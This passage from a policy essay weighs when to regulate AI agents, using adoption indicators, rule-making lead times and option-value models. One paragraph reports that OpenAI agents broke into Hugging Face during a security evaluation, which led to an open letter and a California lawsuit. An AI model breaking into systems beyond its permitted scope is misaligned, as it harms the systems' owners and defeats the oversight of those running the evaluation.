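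Summaries can mislead too. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that a blog post about one LEAP survey left out the nuance in the full report. Good Judgment has a stake in this, since it sells superforecasters' predictions and the post was about when AI would beat them, but the full report is still worth reading.

AI may soon make forecasts much cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, those of what will happen if something else does, as an open challenge. The question about the window is conditional, because a legislator needs to know how much harder a liability statute will be to pass in 2030 if nobody passes one in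 2027.

### Indicators that could separate the two views by 2028

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sort public indicators into three groups: capability and cost, adoption and investment, and productivity and jobs. With earlier general-purpose technologies, changes usually appeared in that order, so productivity statistics will probably move too late to show which view is right by 2028. The Census Bureau's headline figure won't show this either, because both views are compatible with 43% to 50% of firms using AI by then.

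The indicators below should do better. The cut-offs are rough judgements, and a result between them would leave the question open.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Rapid view by end of 2028 | Slow view by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours that generative AI assists | 6.3% (spring 2026) | Above 20% | 12% or less |
| Length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time at OpenAI | About 12 minutes | More than a working day | No prediction |
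| Sunday's share of the tokens that businesses use on Ramp | 6.3% (third quarter of 2026) | Above 10% | About 6% |
| Agents' orders through Stripe, Black Friday to Cyber Monday | About $20 million (2026) | Above $1 billion | Below $200 million |
| Engineering's share of AI spending on Ramp | 72% (October 2026) | Below half, with total spending much higher | Still well over half |
| US firms reporting that AI cut their total employment in six months | 2.0% (winter 2025–26) | Above 10% | Below 5% |
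| Share of agents' orders that no person approves individually | Unpublished | Most orders | A small minority |

If the share of work hours in the first row keeps growing at its current rate, it will be about 12% at the end of 2028, so only a clear acceleration would favour the rapid view. Daily use is also worth watching. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* puts the share of workers who use AI every day at 15% in May 2026.

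The second row can count against the rapid view but not against the slow one, because the slow view allows for fast progress in capability. OpenAI's figure would exceed 24 hours by the end of 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months. If it stayed below two hours, agents would be improving far more slowly on real work than on tests.

Each of the other rows has a weakness. Sunday's share misses agents that work alone on weekdays. Stripe's total could jump because one large shop switched payment companies. Firms may also blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. The case would be strong only if several of these measures moved together.

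Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which results would lead officials to change their plans. Their examples include AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that does more than half of AI research. If METR's trend continues, AI could complete such software projects during 2027. But both examples concern capability, so legislators could treat them as a warning that adoption might speed up, but not as evidence that it had.

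The last row is the most informative for rules about liability and payments, but it is the only one with no published figure. Regulators could now ask payment companies for a quarterly count of "Human Not Present" orders, without first deciding whether the rapid or the slow view is right.

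## How long it takes to make rules for AI agents

Adoption forecasts help estimate when the window for a guardrail will close. Whether rule-makers can act before then depends on lead time, the period from when work on a guardrail starts until it is in force and someone enforces it. Recent lead times range from under a year, for one state law and some technical standards, to more than eight years, for the central part of the European Union's AI Act.

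### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

A guardrail that needs legislation usually goes through five stages. Somebody with the power to act takes up the problem (agenda), officials write a proposal (drafting), legislators turn it into law (adoption), technical bodies work out how firms can comply (standards), and an authority starts checking compliance and punishing violations (enforcement). The table tracks the AI Act's rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, through these stages.

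| Stage | What happened | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation, and the European Commission consulted the public | July 2019 to June 2020 | 11 months |
| Drafting | The Commission wrote its proposal | June 2020 to April 2021 | 10 months |
| Adoption | Parliament and national governments negotiated until the Act came into force | April 2021 to August 2024 | 39 months |
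| Standards | European standards bodies worked on the technical details | From May 2023, still incomplete in July 2026 | Over three years |
| Enforcement | Firms have time to prepare before the rules apply | August 2024 to December 2027 | 40 months |

Because the standards work overlapped with other stages, the total is about eight years and four months. That total covers only the time until the rules start to apply, and penalties come later. The first large fine under the EU's data protection regulation came eight months after it took effect.

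Adoption took so long partly because the technology changed in the meantime. The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by their purpose and had no rules for models that can serve almost any purpose. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for such models. A detailed law on agents proposed in 2027 would probably also have to be revised for new technology before it passed.

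The standards were late too. The committees writing them work by consensus and missed the Commission's target of April 2025. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for systems that analyse CVs, mark exams or assess loan applications from August 2026 to December 2027 (Euronews, 2025). Parliament and the national governments then provisionally agreed to a delay (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*). The governments gave their final approval on 29 June 2026 (HaystackID, *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*).

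The amending law came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, the deadlines are now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The extension is meant to allow time for the standards and other support to be ready before the rules apply.

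The EU therefore took 39 months to adopt the Act and eight to postpone part of it. Delaying obligations is easier than imposing them, and the August deadline forced legislators to decide quickly. But they also used the amending law to ban some additional uses of AI and to give the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A short new rule can evidently become law within a year if legislators add it to a bill they are already considering.

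### How the Act treats agents

The AI Act covers agents under its definition of an AI system, which includes software with "varying levels of autonomy" whose output can influence "physical or virtual environments". It has no separate category for them. The obligations of an agent's makers and users depend mostly on what the agent is for.

The EU AI Act treats an agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk, so from December 2027 its maker will have to design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. An agent that buys office chairs is not high-risk, even if it can spend a million euros without approval. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list without a new law, but only within eight existing areas, which include employment and policing but not ordinary purchasing.

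Authority to spend money thus has little effect on the duties that apply to an agent under the Act, though it matters a great deal for an agent economy. Autonomy matters somewhat more for the general-purpose model inside the agent, because the Commission can consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use when deciding whether it poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties.

The Act also requires AI systems that deal directly with people to be designed so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This duty applies only towards humans, so it does not require a buyer's agent and a seller's agent to identify themselves to each other when they negotiate. The Act also does not create a general register for tracing an agent to its owner.

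The EU's AI Act also does not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake, such as booking a flight for the wrong week. The EU proposed two liability laws in September 2022. One extends the rules on defective products to software, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, more than four years after it was proposed. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a wasted fare. The other would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

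### Guidance and standards written for agents

Singapore moved much faster because it required less. On 22 January 2026 its government launched what it called the world's first framework with a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Agents had begun to join chat tools only at the end of 2024, so the framework probably took about a year at most to develop. The ministry also had a head start because it built on a general AI framework from 2020.

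Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's access and permissions before deploying it, make particular people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. Compliance is voluntary, but according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A court could therefore treat the framework as evidence of what a careful firm would have done, which would give the framework some force without another law.

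In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began formal work on agents in January 2026, when it asked how to secure them. In February it published a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they may access. Congress told NIST to write a general framework for managing AI risk in January 2021, and NIST published it two years later, in January 2023. At that pace, a full framework for agents would appear in early 2028, though NIST can publish narrower guidance sooner.

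NIST's standards are voluntary, like Singapore's framework, but they can become binding indirectly if government buyers demand them or insurers refuse to cover firms that ignore them. They are also well suited to identity formats and other guardrails whose windows seem to close early.

Companies and protocol developers can make rules for their own systems faster still, as with United's ban on outside agents and A2A's signed identity cards. But these rules don't apply elsewhere, and their makers can drop them as easily as they introduced them.

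### State laws

American states can legislate within a year. A California legislator introduced a bill in January 2025 to stop anyone who develops, modifies or uses an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The governor signed it in October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, 11 months after it was introduced. The law is narrow, because a victim must still prove the rest of the case and a defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which was one of Hadfield's worries about agents.

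Colorado had more trouble with a broader law. In May 2024 it became the first state to pass a general law on high-risk AI, which was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026, two years after the law passed, the governor signed a weaker replacement that relies on notices to consumers. The original law's main duties had never taken effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the state replaced the law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department.

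### Existing law in the courts

Judges can apply existing law to AI agents without waiting for new legislation. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did. Its drafters had simple ordering programs in mind, but the wording fits AI agents well. A firm that uses an AI agent to buy steel will therefore usually find it hard to argue that no contract exists.

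Courts have also been unwilling to treat software as a separate wrongdoer. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this in February 2024, 15 months after Moffatt bought the tickets, and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

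Mistakes in trades between two programs are harder to judge. In April 2017 a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading programs to buy from the firm B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and B2C2 sued. Singapore's highest court ruled for B2C2 in February 2020. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges asked what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, since the program could only follow fixed instructions. The same test would work badly for an agent built on a language model, because its programmer may have no idea what prices it will propose.

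Existing law is available immediately, but courts answer new questions years later, and only if somebody sues. Few people will go to court over one wrong hotel booking, and in Anthropic's staff market, the people with the weaker agent didn't notice that they had done worse.

### Lead times compared

| Guardrail | Counted from | Counted to | Lead time | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | Application, December 2027 (planned) | 6 years 7 months | Yes |
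| EU law on defective products | Proposal, September 2022 | Application, December 2026 | 4 years 2 months | Yes |
| EU AI Act, first bans | Proposal, April 2021 | Application, February 2025 | 3 years 9 months | Yes |
| Singapore ruling on trades between programs | Trades, April 2017 | Final judgment, February 2020 | 2 years 10 months | Yes, in Singapore |
| NIST's general AI risk framework | Instruction from Congress, January 2021 | Publication, January 2023 | 2 years | No |
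| Air Canada chatbot ruling | Purchase, November 2022 | Decision, February 2024 | 1 year 3 months | Only on the two parties |
| Singapore's framework for agents | First spread of agents, end of 2024 | Publication, January 2026 | About a year at most | No |
| California's law on the autonomy defence | Bill, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 11 months | Yes |
| Signed identity cards in A2A | Launch of A2A, April 2025 | Stable version, March 2026 | 11 months | No |
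| EU postponement of high-risk rules | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 months | Yes |

The binding rules that took less than a year either changed one point of law or postponed a duty. Broad rules that require many firms to change their systems took much longer.

The figures for laws start with a formal proposal, so they leave out the agenda stage, and they also leave out every proposal that failed. Suppose, for illustration, that a federal liability bill has a 20% chance of passing in each two-year Congress. On average it will pass in the fifth Congress, up to ten years after it is first introduced, even if drafting it took only a month. The chance that it passes within the first two Congresses is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The federal privacy law that the Federal Trade Commission requested in 2000 has had a worse record. For a contested law, the wait for a majority can easily be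 the longest part of the lead time, and its length depends on politics.

### Washington and the states

The main dispute in the United States has been whether states may regulate AI at all. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

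None of these steps was a statute. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and his group has opposed each federal move, according to Broadband Breakfast. Political pressure can still have an effect without a court ruling. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia's bill on the most advanced AI models died in the state senate after a letter from the administration. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then unseated a sitting senator.

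Congress could override state laws in ways the president can't. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have blocked state laws for three years. If such a block began in early 2027 and a state needed a year to legislate after it ended, the state's rule could not take effect until 2031. If adoption is rapid, the window could have closed by then.

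Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from putting new duties on AI developers regarding risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would not affect general law or rules for those who deploy or use AI, so states could still make a business pay for its AI purchasing agent's mistakes. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

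### The "super intelligence" order and the voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order applied the new name to whatever existing law defines as AI, but exempted old rules, contracts and grants. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The idea had gone from a speech to official policy in a week (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026), but some agencies still said "AI" in early December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

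A new legal definition could matter more than the new name, which does nothing on its own to govern agents. A narrow definition might leave out the fairly simple agents that do most of the buying.

The president's June order on AI and cybersecurity, Executive Order 14409, gave agencies as little as 30 days for some tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. But it didn't compel AI companies to share information about their latest models, as Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Orders are quick mainly because they direct the government's own staff. A president usually needs a law that already allows it to put a new duty on private firms.

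On the day of the renaming, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". The companies agreed to four layers of checks on themselves, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". The accord mentions possible future laws, but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

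### Pressure for stronger rules

During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident drew wide attention to the dangers of agents. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

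In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed principles for legislation. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and the waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's December article *AI leaders beg*.

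Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the firms they are supposed to control. Suppose a rule requires outside testing that costs $20 million per model. That is about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but half the yearly revenue of a rival that earns $40 million. The rule could protect Anthropic from competition even if its chief executive sincerely wants safer AI. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by exempting companies that don't train the most powerful models, or by paying for the tests with a levy on revenue. The risk of capture is therefore a weak reason to reject rules altogether, though it is a good reason to check who would bear their cost.

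Regulatory capture may be a bigger danger with agents that buy and sell. A law requiring every agent to register in one company's directory would let that company charge a fee for each new agent and make its position very hard to challenge.

California has used existing law instead. On 16 November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state filed within four months of the incident, far faster than Congress could have passed a law. A final judgment could take years, but the case has already shown other companies that they may have to defend their safeguards in court.

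Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democratic leaders support a bill and could push one through. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged strong legislation much more likely, although it found little sign that AI had decided many races. Trump could veto any bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

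### Political openness and ease of change

These events are good evidence that American politics is becoming more open to AI rules. In Kingdon's terms, a problem that people care about and a change of political mood have appeared at the same time. But most of the proposals concern how companies train and test powerful models. They would do little to settle who owns a purchasing agent or who pays when it makes a mistake, so the policy window for rules on those questions may be much narrower.

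Political openness also has to be weighed against the cost of change, which can rise at the same time. For example, an identity check might cost each shop $2,000 to install. If 1,000 shops accept agents today, the total is $2 million, but few politicians have heard of the problem and they would accept a cost of only $1 million. If a million shops accept agents by 2030, the total is $2 billion. After a huge fraud, politicians might be willing to impose $1 billion, which is a thousand times more than before but still only half the cost of the check.

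A liability law doesn't require shops to install anything, so its cost may grow slowly while public anger grows fast. The fraud could then make it possible to pass a law that couldn't have passed before.

In late 2026, agent protocols still seem fairly easy to change, and federal politics seems to be starting to open to AI rules. However, companies and standards groups can change the protocols soonest, and they don't need a vote in Congress. If they settle on formats without proper identity checks while Congress debates the training of models, the chance to add those checks easily could be lost during the most active period of AI politics so far.

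## Acting now or waiting: how the choice depends on timelines

Legislators could start writing rules for agents in 2027, or wait a few years and write better ones. The right choice depends on how likely the window is to close while they wait and how much they would learn by waiting. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly in environmental policy, where mistakes can be permanent.

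### Option value

Option value is what people gain by delaying a choice that is hard to reverse until they know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea for projects that destroy part of the natural environment. (Environmental economists call it "quasi-option value", because plain "option value" has another meaning in their field.)

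OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that could become farmland. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that clearing the forest now brings benefits worth 100. There is a 40% chance that its plants contain valuable medicines, which would make keeping it worth 200. Otherwise it is worth 20. Keeping the forest is therefore worth 92 on average, so clearing looks better. But if a one-year survey would show what the plants contain, the government can wait for the result, keep the forest if the plants are valuable, and otherwise clear it a year late for a benefit of 90. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 90 = 134 on average. The option value is 34, the gain over clearing now. If no survey could show what the plants contain, waiting would only lose a year of crops.

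If agents spread without a guardrail, businesses may be unable to go back. But rules can be hard to reverse too, because firms can't recover what they spent on compliance, and those that profit from a rule will defend it.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, weighs these two kinds of irreversibility against each other. In his example, a government can spend $2 billion, which it can't get back, to stop the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant each year. Each ton does $20 of damage for every year it stays in the environment. In ten years that figure will either fall to $10 or rise to $30, with equal probability. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation favours acting now, since the benefits are worth $2.5 billion. But waiting ten years is better by $87 million, because there is an even chance that the damage will fall to $10 a ton, which is too low to justify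 the spending.

If 1% of the pollutant disappears each year instead of 2%, the damage is harder to reverse, and acting now is better by $162 million. But if the damage per ton could turn out to be $0 or $40, the greater uncertainty makes waiting better again, by $341 million, even with the longer-lasting pollutant.

The economist Charles Sims notes that in environmental policy, how hard it is to reverse the policy often matters more than how hard it is to reverse the damage. For agents, this probably varies by guardrail. Delay is the bigger danger for an identity format, which is easy to include early and hard to add once thousands of shops use a protocol without one. A lasting mistake may be the bigger danger for a detailed law on how companies must design agents. Early rules can last for decades, as Section 230's protection of websites has since 1996, but some are easy enough to undo. Colorado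 replaced its AI law before the main duties took effect.

### Slowing adoption while people learn about harms

A government can also slow adoption while it learns. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models when that would be best for society. In the model, every industry can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology is by then, and some of the industries using it can't switch back.

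People in this model learn by watching time pass. Let *μ* be the probability that a disaster will ever happen, and *λ* the rate at which it arrives if it is going to. After *t* years without a disaster,

*μ*(*t*) = *μ*₀e^(−*λt*) / (*μ*₀e^(−*λt*) + 1 − *μ*₀)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster (*μ*) and an average wait of 20 years, so *λ* is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

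They also assume that half of the industries using the technology couldn't go back, and that the yearly damage would be one to five times an industry's output. The safest industry, where the damage would equal output, should adopt once the new technology's advantage in output exceeds 1.25*μ*. This threshold is 25% at the start, when the two technologies are equally good. If the new one pulls ahead by 0.6 percentage points a year, that industry should adopt after about 18 years, and full adoption should take about 40.

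If the new technology's lead grows by 1.8 points a year, the safest industry should adopt it after about nine years, but full adoption should take almost 60. A better technology should take longer to spread fully because its potential damage also grows faster, and because its future benefits are so large that a few years' delay hardly reduces their total value.

Companies would adopt sooner than this because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each industry could correct this. If a disaster would cause other people yearly harm equal to the industry's whole yearly output, the tax for the slower-growing technology would start at about 36% of output. A government that can't calculate such taxes could let less dangerous industries adopt freely and ban the technology in the others until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a "regulatory sandbox",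 although regulators usually use that term for a supervised trial.

The 40- and 60-year figures are poor guides to how fast agents should spread. The 20% figure is simply twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume the two technologies start at equal quality, so early adoption brings almost no benefit. They find that when the damage would be smaller than the benefit, a faster-improving technology should spread faster. Their argument for delay is therefore much stronger for agents in a pathogen laboratory than for agents that order office chairs. They also acknowledge that faster adoption can be best if rules prevent misuse, so effective rules reduce the need for a slowdown.

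### Harms that only appear in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn equally fast whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only by using the technology.

His model has two periods, which can stand for years. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that full adoption of agents brings a benefit of 1 each year, but there is a 35% chance that agents are harmful and also do damage of 3 each year. If they are harmful, the chance of finding out in the first year equals the share of the economy that uses them. Without any learning, full adoption would lose 0.05 a year on average (1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05), so not adopting would be best.

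| What people can learn and undo | Best adoption in year 1 | Expected gain over two years |
|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing | None | 0 |
| They learn from use and can remove agents | 100% | 0.60 |
| They learn from use but can't remove agents | 46% | 0.10 |
| A 1% trial reveals any harm, and they can't remove agents | 1% | 0.64 |

When people can remove agents, they should adopt them fully despite an expected small loss in the first year, because there is a 65% chance that agents prove safe and bring a benefit of 1 in the second year. If people can't remove them, full adoption would lose 0.10 over the two years, so the best choice is to adopt partly and see whether agents prove safe.

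The last row instead assumes that a tiny trial reveals everything. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that when people learn from use, it matters a great deal how much use they need. If a tiny trial is enough, it causes very little irreversible harm. It even does better than full adoption of removable agents, because only 1% of the economy is exposed to the risk in the first year. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans also recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage.

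A small trial is enough to reveal some of the harms that agents might cause. In Anthropic's staff market, 69 participants were enough to show that weaker agents got worse deals. But a chain reaction among millions of agents might never appear in a market that small. Gans warns that laboratory tests can find a system's direct effects but not the effects that arise as people change their behaviour in response. For harms that small trials can miss, it makes sense to allow wider use only where someone can quickly suspend the agents.

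### An illustrative model of when to start

How fast the window is closing also matters. Suppose a guardrail has a lead time of *L* years, and that the hazard rate, the chance per year that its window will close if it is still open, is *h*. If legislators start now, the probability that the rule arrives in time is

e^(−*hL*)

If they first wait *w* years to learn more, it is

e^(−*h*(*L* + *w*))

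The table uses a lead time of four years and a delay of three. All the numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the hazard rate for any of these guardrails. (Strictly, *h* is a continuous rate, so a value of 0.3 means a 26% chance of closing within a year.)

| Hazard rate *h* | Average time until the window closes | In time if begun now | In time after a three-year wait | Probability lost by waiting |
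|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | 82% | 70% | 11 points |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 67% | 50% | 17 points |
| 0.19 | 5.3 years | 47% | 26% | 20 points |
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 14% | 3% | 11 points |
| 1 | 1 year | 2% | 0.1% | 2 points |

(Some differences look slightly off because of rounding.)

A later rule should be better, because its authors will know more. Let *E* be the value of the early rule and *B* the value of the better-informed one. Starting now is the better choice if

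*E*e^(−*hL*) > *B*e^(−*h*(*L* + *w*)), or *E*/*B* > e^(−*hw*)

With a three-year wait and *h* at 0.1, acting now is better only if the early rule is worth more than 74% as much as the later one. If *h* is 0.3, the threshold falls to 41%. The lead time drops out of this comparison, so it affects how much is at stake but not which choice is better.

The probability lost by waiting is largest when *h* = ln((*L* + *w*)/*L*)/*w*, which is ln(7/4)/3, or about 0.19. If the window closes much more slowly than that, the rule will probably arrive in time even if legislators wait. If it closes much faster, the rule will probably be too late even if they start now, so they should look for something quicker.

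Suppose a technical standard takes six months. With *h* at 0.5, it has a 78% chance of arriving in time, against 14% for the four-year law. If officials could work on only one, the standard would be the better choice even if it were worth only 18% as much as the law. With *h* at 0.1, it would have to be worth at least 71% as much. Very fast adoption therefore favours standards, payment limits and platform rules over statutes, even if a statute would be better once in force.

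A constant hazard rate is unrealistic if agents spread along an S-curve, because the window would be unlikely to close at first and much more likely to close later. Suppose *h* is 0.05 for three years and 0.4 after that. Legislators who start now have a 58% chance of success, and those who wait three years have a 17% chance, even though the window is unlikely to close during the wait. A law begun in 2027 takes effect in 2031, and one begun in 2030 takes effect in 2034, so the harm from waiting depends on how likely the window is to close between 2031 and 2034. Slow adoption in 2027 is therefore weak evidence that waiting is safe.

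### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that an early rule is imperfect but useful, but such a rule could also do harm. Suppose the better-informed rule is worth 1, and an early rule has a 60% chance of being worth 0.9 and a 40% chance of doing harm, in which case it is worth −0.5. On average, the early rule is worth 34% as much as the better-informed one. This is below the 41% threshold, so legislators should wait even when *h* is 0.3.

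This result changes if legislators can revise the rule. If a review after two years would limit the harm to −0.1, the early rule is worth 0.50 on average. Legislators should then start now if *h* is 0.3, but still wait if it is 0.1. An expiry date or a compulsory review can therefore make an early rule worthwhile. This only works if legislators will change a bad rule, which is far from certain once companies have built a business on it.

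The model also treats a late rule as worthless, but the American car safety law of 1966 saved many lives although it came very late. If a rule keeps half its value after the window closes, the early version has to be worth about 86%, rather than 41%, of the later one to justify acting now when *h* is 0.3. This strengthens the case for waiting on liability and disclosure rules, which legislators can apply to new agents at any time. It barely changes the case for waiting on protocol design, where a late change may achieve almost nothing.

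### Acting early

SIPRI's case for acting early is strongest for guardrails that are quick to make and lose most of their value if they come late. In its essay, SIPRI calls for shared norms for how agents treat one another and neutral test environments where agents from different companies can interact. It suggests that ITU, the network of national AI safety institutes, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could coordinate the test environments.

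None of this necessarily requires a legislature, and the tests would produce the knowledge that later rules need. The controlled pilots that Tomašev and colleagues want have the same advantage. Starting this work now closes off very few later options. But neither group estimates how fast the window is closing, so their arguments less strongly support a detailed binding law that would take years to pass and be hard to revise.

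### Using slow adoption to prepare

Partnership on AI argues that poor reliability and security have held agents back, giving policymakers time to prepare. Its research agenda has 12 main questions and 45 narrower ones about how agents work, what effects they have and which interventions succeed.

The premise has weakened since 2025, which industry leaders had named the "year of agentic exploration", because many large organisations now report scaling agents. But in the model, preparing during the wait is much better than simply waiting. Suppose three years of preparation cut the remaining lead time from four years to two, because officials have already drafted the rule and tested the standards. At a hazard rate of 0.1, the chance that a law begun after the wait arrives in time rises from 50% to 61%. At 0.3, it rises from 12% to 22%, still well below the 30% chance for a law begun now.

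Even very good research doesn't have this advantage if it leaves the lead time unchanged. A regulator that spends three years answering all 57 questions before it starts drafting has still delayed its rules by three years.

### Building resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan mainly recommend that governments treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right and build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. They think drastic measures designed to control a superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Since AI causes harm when people deploy it, there are many places to intervene besides its development.

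Kapoor and Narayanan also object to basing policy on probabilities of AI risk. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but nobody has comparable data on AI disasters. The same objection applies to the hazard rate *h* in the timing model, but a legislator who refuses to estimate it still has to choose between starting and waiting. It may be easier to work out how low *h* would have to be to justify waiting. If an early rule seems worth about 60% as much as a later one, a three-year wait is right only if *h* is below about 0.17, meaning that the window would stay open for more than about six years on average.

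*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) calls a government measure extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly argue against trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands by restricting access to models. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If restrictions can gain only a few months, Kapoor and Narayanan would use the time to strengthen defences, for example by helping schools and hospitals find security flaws. They cite software that has found such flaws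 faster than people for years. Both attackers and defenders could download it freely, and it became one of the defenders' main tools.

In an agent economy, resilience could mean that a shop keeps enough staff to take orders when its agents fail, and that banks can reverse an agent's mistaken payments. These measures are useful however fast agents spread. They also slow the growth of dependence on agents, which keeps some windows for governance open longer. But they wouldn't stop a protocol without proper identity checks from becoming the standard.

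Resilience also takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it requires many agencies to pass laws, spend money and share information, and that the American federal government isn't good at this. The people who would have to pay for a backup have the least reason to do so while their agents work well.

### Avoiding premature rules

Some people would rather have no rules than early ones, because mistaken rules can prevent useful products from appearing. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it emerged that product liability might be extended. That is fairly good evidence that even the prospect of liability can discourage inventors, but it doesn't show whether patients lost useful implants or were spared dangerous ones.

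Encryption is another warning about early regulation. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself a way into private messages. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the government had weakened encryption, agent payments in 2026 would be much less secure.

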